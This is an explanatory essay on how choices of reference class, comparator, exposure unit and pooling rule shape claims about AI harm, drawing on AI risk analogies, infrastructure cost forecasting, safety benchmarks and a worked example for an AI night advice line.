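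Small differences can also multiply. Suppose that for each choice, one option makes the chatbot look 1.5 times as dangerous, one makes it look 1.5 times safer, and one makes no difference. If the chatbot would otherwise look exactly as dangerous as its comparator, the most alarming combination makes it look

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

times as dangerous. The most reassuring makes it look less than a seventh as dangerous, so the two extremes differ by a factor of about 58. No single choice moved the result by more than half. However, 141 of the 243 combinations give a result within a factor of 1.5 of equality, so someone who wants an extreme answer has to lean the same way again and again.

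### Chimpanzees, retrievers and ballpoint pens

Analogies leave even more freedom, because nobody has to count anything. In *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that people often choose analogies for the image they evoke. His examples include Hinton's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison with a superior alien species. In another, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra repeats a podcast's suggestion that developing AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which could tear off your face as an adult however well you raise it.

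Matthew Barnett asks why an AI should be compared to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee comparison shows how an AI could end up with dangerous goals, but not that this is likely.

Whether to compare an AI to a dog or a chimpanzee depends on why the two animals behave differently. People have bred dogs to live with humans over many generations, whereas a chimpanzee raised in a house is still a wild animal. To choose between the comparisons, we need research on whether training changes an AI's goals as deeply as breeding changed dogs, or only as much as an upbringing changes a chimpanzee.

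People who play down the danger choose convenient analogies too. Some compare AI with a toaster or Google Maps, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun has compared it with ballpoint pens. Cotra objects that programmers wrote the code for what Google Maps should do, while nobody builds modern AI systems that way. The pen is a reasonable comparison for arguing that a user shares the blame for a harmful text, but a poor one for an AI agent that works for hours without supervision, because a pen does nothing by itself. Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons has the same flaw, since he was talking about AI taking over and nuclear weapons don't launch themselves.

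Long lists of precedents can also mislead. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) offers historical analogies for thirteen risks from superintelligence. An author who looks for a precedent for each danger chooses cases by their outcomes, so the collection can illustrate how things might go wrong but not how often they do. Similarly, a list of past panics over harmless technologies can't show how often such fears turn out to be unfounded.

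Matthew Barnett's remedy is to rely much less on analogies and argue from detailed evidence about AI instead. One critic replied that Barnett had used an analogy himself when he illustrated what he expected by describing AIs as "born directly into our society" and shaped by people to fill human roles, which makes them sound like children. The critic thought a hidden analogy was worse than an open one, because readers are less likely to challenge it. Barnett answered that he had presented the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument.

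Another critic objected to his calling that picture a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, because deciding what counts as straightforward also relies on intuition, and an analogy at least makes the argument clear. Others thought it reasonable to ask for more rigour, but not to give up analogies, which are a main way of thinking about things that don't exist yet.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Matthew Barnett accepts analogies that are used to explain an idea. He is right that a vivid image doesn't make what it depicts more likely. But as his critics point out, any forecast has to assume that future AI will resemble something we already know, even if that is only today's AI.

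He also said he got far more pushback for comparing AI with domesticated animals than he would expect for comparing it with aliens, at least on forums like LessWrong, where many people worry about AI. He admitted that his memory might be unreliable. Someone replied that people have limited time and prefer to criticise bad arguments for conclusions they think are wrong. This is understandable, but if most members of a forum share a view, bad arguments for it will get less criticism. The forum as a whole then behaves like the people with the saliva strips, even if each criticism is fair.

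### Signs of motivated choice

We usually can't observe people's motives, but some patterns are more common when someone wants a particular answer.

One sign that a comparison was picked to suit a conclusion is that the speaker chose the class after learning its rate. Philip Morris could look up the published risks of milk and pepper before deciding to print them. This sign isn't conclusive, because the rates for familiar hazards like driving are public, and someone choosing a class fairly may already know them. It helps to ask what rule put these cases in the class, and whether the same rule would include others with different rates. If Philip Morris's rule was "everyday exposures that someone has linked to a disease", it would also include exposures with a relative risk below 1.19.

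Another sign is a unit or comparator that changes between claims. A company might report harms per user one year and per message the next, after its users have started sending more messages. In 2023 Tesla merged two categories of manual driving, which changed a comparator in its favour, although Goodall couldn't establish why the company did it. Sometimes a new question does need a new unit. If the company has published enough data, a reader can check the effect of the change by calculating both claims in both units.

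People may also drop a reference class when it leads to a conclusion they don't want on another question. Someone who compares chatbots with cars to show that some deaths are tolerable may drop the comparison when discussing licences and compulsory safety equipment. Someone who compares AI with nuclear weapons to argue for strict controls may not want to discuss why no country has used one in war since 1945. Either could point to a relevant difference, but they would then have to consider whether it also weakens their original comparison.

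The last sign is that every doubtful choice favours the same side. If someone picked at random among the 243 comparisons above, the chance that all five choices would favour the same side is only 2 in 243. Honest analysts don't pick at random, and one sensible principle might guide several choices, so this pattern is a reason to look more closely, not proof of bias. By contrast, Teoh and colleagues counted the doubtful crashes against Waymo, even though this made their result less striking.

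### What a speaker's interest shows

A comparison isn't wrong just because the person making it stands to gain. MacCoun (1998), reviewing research on bias, cites the sociologist Robert Merton's account of a scientific norm that people should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. Waymo has an obvious interest in showing that its cars are safe, but anyone who dismissed its figures for that reason would have been wrong about the cars, since the Insurance Institute's study also found that they crash much less than human drivers.

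An interest is still a good reason to check more carefully, especially for what is missing. *Background must be examined*, a letter to the *BMJ* about a study of passive smoking, recommends considering the many analyses that researchers could have published but didn't. Law's review of the book on second-hand smoke criticises the author for not disclosing that he was a consultant to the tobacco industry. It separately criticises the book for not examining respiratory disease in children, which would have been a serious omission whoever had written it.

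We can calculate roughly how much a speaker's freedom to choose should matter. Suppose a safe system looks good in 90 percent of reasonable comparisons and a dangerous one in 10 percent. If someone picks a comparison at random and the system looks good, that result is nine times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. Now suppose a company tries ten independent comparisons and publishes only the best. A safe system is almost certain to look good in at least one, but a dangerous system has a

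1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

chance of doing so too. A good result is then only about 1.5 times as likely for a safe system. The published comparison has become weak evidence of safety, but it hasn't become evidence of danger.

The same calculation applies to a critic who tries ten comparisons and publishes the most alarming one. Plaintiffs' lawyers, campaigners, rival companies and researchers who want an exciting result also have interests. Kahan, in *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says studies have found motivated reasoning even in expert scientists' careful evaluations of evidence, and warns that we may notice it only in people who disagree with us.

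## How can evaluators and forecasters make the choice explicit?

Knowing a good base rate doesn't help if people are free to ignore it. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes at length a passage from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, about what happened when Seymour Fox told Kahneman's curriculum team how earlier teams had fared. Nobody questioned whether the figures were relevant, but the team quietly stopped discussing them and carried on. The team would have found the figures harder to ignore if someone had required it to write them down and explain why its own forecast was different.

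### Reference class forecasting

Some governments require builders of roads and railways to use a similar method, called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) divides it into three steps. The forecaster finds a class of similar finished projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution.

For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 finished projects. In 80 percent of them, the final cost was no more than 32 percent above the estimate. A planner who expects a road to cost £100 million and will accept only a 20 percent risk of exceeding the budget should therefore ask for £132 million. A planner who can accept a 50 percent risk needs only £115 million. The past projects supply the distribution of overruns, but the choice of budget depends on how much risk the funder will tolerate.

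In 2003 the UK Treasury told departments to correct for optimism in this way, and the Department for Transport adopted Flyvbjerg's percentages the next year. Consultants soon applied them to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a total of about £320 million, including a 25 percent allowance for risk and optimism. The consultants calculated that the project needed £400 million to be 80 percent sure of staying within budget. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) still requires explicit adjustments, which officials should base on past forecasting errors for similar proposals. They can reduce an adjustment later, but only in proportion to the risks they have prevented.

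Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun on British projects fell from 38 percent before the rule to 5 percent after it. However, the earlier figure comes from 50 public projects of many kinds and the later one from 39 completed transport projects, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Park also compared the British projects with 68 American transport projects whose planners had used another method. The share that finished within budget was 62 percent in Britain, where the target was 50 percent, and 53 percent in the United States, where the target was 70 percent.

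Adding money to every budget will reduce the average overrun even if forecasters are no better at telling which projects will go wrong. That may explain much of the reduction in Britain. The British projects ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. The method seems to have removed most of the average bias, but individual projects remained hard to predict.

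In *Reference class forecasting* (2025), Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly favourable results, provided that the past projects were similar enough and the data good enough. One study of 52 projects found that narrower classes gave more accurate forecasts but left fewer projects to base them on. In Iceland, where road forecasts were already fairly accurate, one researcher saw no clear reason to switch to the method. But *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* (2019) describes a Danish project costing 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives even though its planners had used reference class forecasting.

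Most questions about AI harm don't meet the conditions that make the method work for roads. Hundreds of roads have been finished, their final costs are known, and new ones are built in much the same way. An AI system, by contrast, may have only a few predecessors, its developer may change it every few months, and often nobody records what happened to its users. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may fail to predict extreme outcomes. Even for ordinary IT systems, the suggested adjustments run from 10 to 200 percent. The method can still work for robotaxi crashes, which are frequent and well recorded. For most other AI harms, its main lesson is that forecasters should have to state their class and justify any departure from it.

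### A procedure for choosing

An analyst can do that in seven steps.

1. State the job of the comparison, which may be to predict a harm, rank it, judge whether it is acceptable or choose rules for it.
2. Fix the outcome, the population, the unit of exposure and the period, as the SORT template does for AI incidents.
3. List the candidate classes before looking up their rates.
4. Record the reasons for and against each class, including the rejected ones.
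5. Give each class a weight and explain it.
6. Report the result for every class as well as the combined figure.
7. Say what evidence would change the choice.

The third step does the most to prevent people from choosing a class because it gives the answer they want. It is also the hardest to carry out honestly, since anyone who studies AI harm already knows roughly how dangerous driving is. Evaluators can ask someone who hasn't seen the AI system's figures to draw up the list. Or they can write a rule for membership, such as "every service on which teenagers can talk privately with strangers or software", and include everything that fits it.

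Evaluators and forecasters can briefly explain why they accepted or rejected each reference class. HM Treasury, for example, asks officials comparing options for a project to explain each rating in a brief paragraph, including the ratings of options they reject. Explaining a rejected class is often more informative than explaining an accepted one, because critics can see whether the analyst overlooked their favourite comparison or considered it and found a fault.

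If the system has its own record, the credibility formula can determine how much weight that record gets. Dividing the remaining weight among several reference classes takes judgement. Cantarelli and colleagues describe methods that give more weight to the most similar past projects, but in some of them the similarity scores are expert opinions.

In the last step, the analyst commits to something that critics can check later. In Flyvbjerg's version, project managers may use a smaller adjustment only if they have evidence that they estimate costs much better than their colleagues did. An AI company could similarly promise to stop using last year's model as a reference class if the new model failed a specified test.

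### Combining several classes

Suppose an analyst is estimating the chance that a company that installs a new AI agent will have a serious accident within a year. Three reference classes give 1, 5 and 40 percent, and their arithmetic mean is 15.3 percent.

Many forecasters would use the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 5 percent becomes 5/95. The analyst multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

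∛(1/99 × 5/95 × 40/60) ≈ 0.071

Converting back to a probability gives 0.071 / 1.071, or about 6.6 percent. Suppose a critic persuades the analyst that the 40 percent class doesn't belong.

| Pooling rule | All three classes | Without the 40% class |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 2.3% |

The highest and lowest of these results differ almost sevenfold, even though the three rates stay the same. A reader who sees only "we combined several reference classes and got 3 percent" can't tell how much of that figure comes from the evidence, so the analyst has to state both the pooling rule and the list of classes.

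The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one class is correct and the analyst has no idea which. With rates of 1, 5 and 40 percent, a hundred companies at each rate would have 46 accidents among 300, or 15.3 percent. The geometric mean has done better on some sets of past forecasting questions, where each estimate came from a person with part of the relevant information. People still disagree about which should be the default. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10 percent from one expert and 1 percent from another and doesn't know which to trust. It favours the arithmetic mean, which gives 5.5 percent, over the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2 percent.

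Each rule can also give a single estimate too much influence. The highest estimate largely determines the arithmetic mean, while one estimate close to zero can pull the geometric mean down almost without limit. If the lowest class gave 0.001 percent instead of 1 percent, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 15.3 to 15.0 percent, but the geometric mean would fall from 6.6 to 0.7 percent.

Some critics think that arguing about weights is a distraction from asking why the classes differ. Yudkowsky prefers reasoning about causes, and Cantarelli and colleagues report a similar complaint about reference class forecasting, that it corrects for past overruns without explaining them. In the example, suppose the analyst discovers that companies in the 1 percent class had a person approve each of the agent's actions, companies in the 40 percent class didn't, and the 5 percent class mixed the two.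 The analyst can then stop averaging and find out how companies will use the new agent. If 30 percent of them will switch approval off, the estimate is

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 1% = 12.7%

The weights now describe what customers do, so a survey could show that they are wrong. This makes them much better than weights that express how relevant a class feels, and when someone can find such a cause, it matters more than the pooling rule. But the causal story may be mistaken. Perhaps companies that skip approval are careless in other ways too, and approval itself prevents very little. Causal models can also be combined with reference classes. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study, based on simulated decisions, in which the combination had a smaller error than either alone.

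### Tying the analyst's hands

Preregistration means publishing the planned analysis before seeing the results. In the earlier example, a company that tries ten comparisons and publishes the best has a 65 percent chance of making a dangerous system look good. If the company had to name one comparison before seeing any results, the chance would be 10 percent.

Medical trials provide some evidence that preregistration works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published later did, after researchers had begun registering that outcome in advance. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Preregistration is also less useful when the data are already public, because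 the analyst may have seen them. A robotaxi company's preregistered comparison would be much more convincing if it used next year's crashes rather than last year's.

An analyst can also run the comparison under every defensible set of choices and report all the results, as Orben and Przybylski did for teenagers and technology. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues used the same method and reached a more worrying conclusion. So the method shows how much the answer varies among the choices the analyst included, but not which choices belong. The share of analyses that reach a verdict is also not the probability that the verdict is true. If a chatbot looked safe in 200 of 243 possible comparisons, that might only mean that the analyst had thought of more ways to make it look safe. Knowing which choices reverse the verdict is more useful than knowing that share.

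In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and say beforehand what results would count against each of them. The follow-up study to the 2022 extinction-risk tournament was an adversarial collaboration between forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who weren't. Their estimates stayed far apart, but the study traced much of the disagreement in the tournament to differences in worldview. Even without producing agreement, such a project can save people a long argument about the reference class by showing that they differ over something else.

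People sometimes seem to disagree only because they have different outcomes in mind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. The experts gave their ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's, and could then revise their own. Anyone who had misread a definition could correct the mistake, so the disagreement that remained was more likely to be real.

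The experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming no extra precautions. But the definition of a catastrophe covered either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Taken literally, that equates one death with $100,000. Two experts could give the same probability while one imagined a pandemic and the other a stock market crash. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10 percent line.

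### Benchmarks and compliance data

People who test AI models also choose reference classes, often without saying so. A safety benchmark is a standard set of test prompts, and its usual result is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on such pass or fail rates. The denominator is the number of test prompts, which has no fixed relation to what people actually ask.

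Yu and colleagues propose an adjustment:

unrefused harmful requests per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that make such a request

The shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The formula was applied to several models, and these results are for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated unrefused requests per query |
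|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 |

(The paper's main text swaps some of the figures for violence and sexual content. These follow its appendix, which agrees with the formula.)

All four refusal rates are above 80 percent, but the estimates in the last column vary about a thousandfold. The estimate for sexual content is about 170 times the estimate for hate, because the model failed four times as often on requests for sexual content and people made such requests 42 times as often. The estimates for violence and sexual content differ tenfold even though their refusal rates are nearly the same.

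These estimates are rough because WildChat's users may not be typical, and a model may refuse more or fewer of their requests than of the test prompts. The last column also leaves out how bad each failure is. Someone who thinks an unrefused request about self-harm does more than about 1,000 times as much damage as one for sexual content should still put self-harm first.

Yu and colleagues show how to include severity by estimating what a medium-sized platform might owe each year for copyright violations. They multiply the number of queries by the frequency of suspicious requests, the model's failure rate, the chance of legal action and a typical court award, and get about $10,000. But awards within two standard deviations of the typical figure range from about $345 to $2.9 million. Using those awards instead gives estimates from about $100 to $1 million, so an analyst should report the range.

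Evaluators can also go wrong by using data collected for another purpose. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that companies testing self-driving cars have had to file in California. The reports count disengagements, which are times when the automated system stops driving during a test. California's motor vehicle department says the reports are records of each company's activity and are not meant for comparing companies. Companies test on different roads and in different ways, and a cautious company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt could easily report more disengagements than a reckless one.

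Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract". The evaluator starts from the claim, then specifies the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use and how events get into the data. The contract also covers who controls the data and who chose the comparator, which matters because the company that runs a system usually has the best records and can define the events and pick the baseline. Because outsiders often couldn't do the evaluation at all, Lin and colleagues would still include companies, but want them to disclose these choices and let others repeat the work. They also warn that exposure may be impossible to recover later if nobody records it from the start. Theirs is a position paper with no new data, so whether such contracts improve evaluations is still unknown.

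### A completed record

Imagine a health service is thinking of buying an AI assistant to answer its night-time advice line. The supplier claims the assistant will miss fewer emergencies than the nurses who answer the line now. An analyst at the health service might fill in this record. All the figures are invented for this example.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In its first year, the assistant will miss fewer emergencies than the nurses do |
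| Job | Prediction. The record doesn't say what rate is acceptable |
| Outcome | The caller hears that it is safe to stay at home, then dies or enters intensive care within 48 hours |
| Population | Adults who call at night |
| Exposure and period | About 200,000 calls over 12 months |
| Comparator | Nurses on the same line last year, at 4 missed emergencies per 10,000 calls |
| Source of data | Hospital records, except that the supplier provided the results of the AI pilots |
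| Order of work | The analyst listed the classes on 3 March and looked up the rates on 10 March |
| Pooling rule | Weighted arithmetic mean |

The analyst considered four classes and rejected one.

| Class | Missed per 10,000 calls | Weight | Reason for | Reason against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants in daytime pilots | 2 | 0.5 | Same technology | Staff checked the advice, and there were only 3 cases in 15,000 calls |
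| Call handlers who follow a script | 6 | 0.3 | Similar callers, also at night | A person may notice a frightened voice |
| Older triage software | 10 | 0.2 | No person on the line | Far less capable |
| Symptom-checking websites | Unknown | Rejected | Millions of users | Nobody knows how many users later fell ill |

The combined estimate is

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.8

missed emergencies per 10,000 calls. That would be 96 in a year, compared with 80 for the nurses, so the forecast doesn't support the supplier's claim. Across the three classes, the estimate runs from 40 to 200 a year.

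The record also shows how easily this conclusion changes. Without the older software, the estimate falls to 3.5 per 10,000 and the assistant appears safer than the nurses. It also appears safer, at 3.8, if the analyst keeps all three classes but uses a weighted geometric mean. The supplier's pilots can't settle the matter, because 3 cases in 15,000 calls are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.8 per 10,000. The sensible conclusion is that nobody yet knows which is safer, and that the argument should be about whether the older software is relevant.

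Under "what would change the choice", the analyst proposes a trial of 50,000 night calls. At their usual rate, the nurses would miss about 20 emergencies in that many calls. If the assistant misses 10 or fewer, the analyst will drop the older software from the list, and if it misses 30 or more, the analyst will drop the pilots. If the assistant were exactly as safe as the nurses, the analyst would still drop the software about 1 percent of the time and the pilots about 2 percent of the time.

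### How people can game the record, and what it costs

A supplier who wanted a lower estimate could still get one without writing anything false. Suppose the rules required equal weights, which would put the estimate at 6 per 10,000. The supplier could lower it to 3.7 by listing the pilots as five separate clinics, each with a rate of 2. The supplier could also shorten the 48 hours to 12, so that fewer deaths counted, or prepare ten records and submit the one with the lowest estimate. Public registration makes it harder to choose among records this way, but a registration date can't prove that the analyst hadn't already seen the rates.

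Planners may also make more optimistic forecasts once they know that someone will adjust them, a risk Park mentions. A planner who wants a road to appear to cost £100 million after the 32 percent adjustment can submit an estimate of £76 million. Flyvbjerg thinks reference class forecasting has little potential where people misstate costs on purpose, unless they face independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts. Park reports that Kahneman was more hopeful about such cases but also wanted an independent agency to check the forecasts.

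Reviews like this take time and money, and many of the figures they need don't exist until somebody pays to collect them. Caution can also lead people to reject something worthwhile. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 dams and other hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and wouldn't have improved the economic results overall. If the health service turned the assistant down because of the 4.8 estimate, and the true rate was 2, the line would miss 40 more emergencies a year than it had to.

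A full record is worthwhile mainly when a decision is expensive or hard to reverse. A newspaper article that compares a chatbot with cars would need only a sentence or two giving the comparator, the unit of exposure and one comparison that supports the opposite conclusion.
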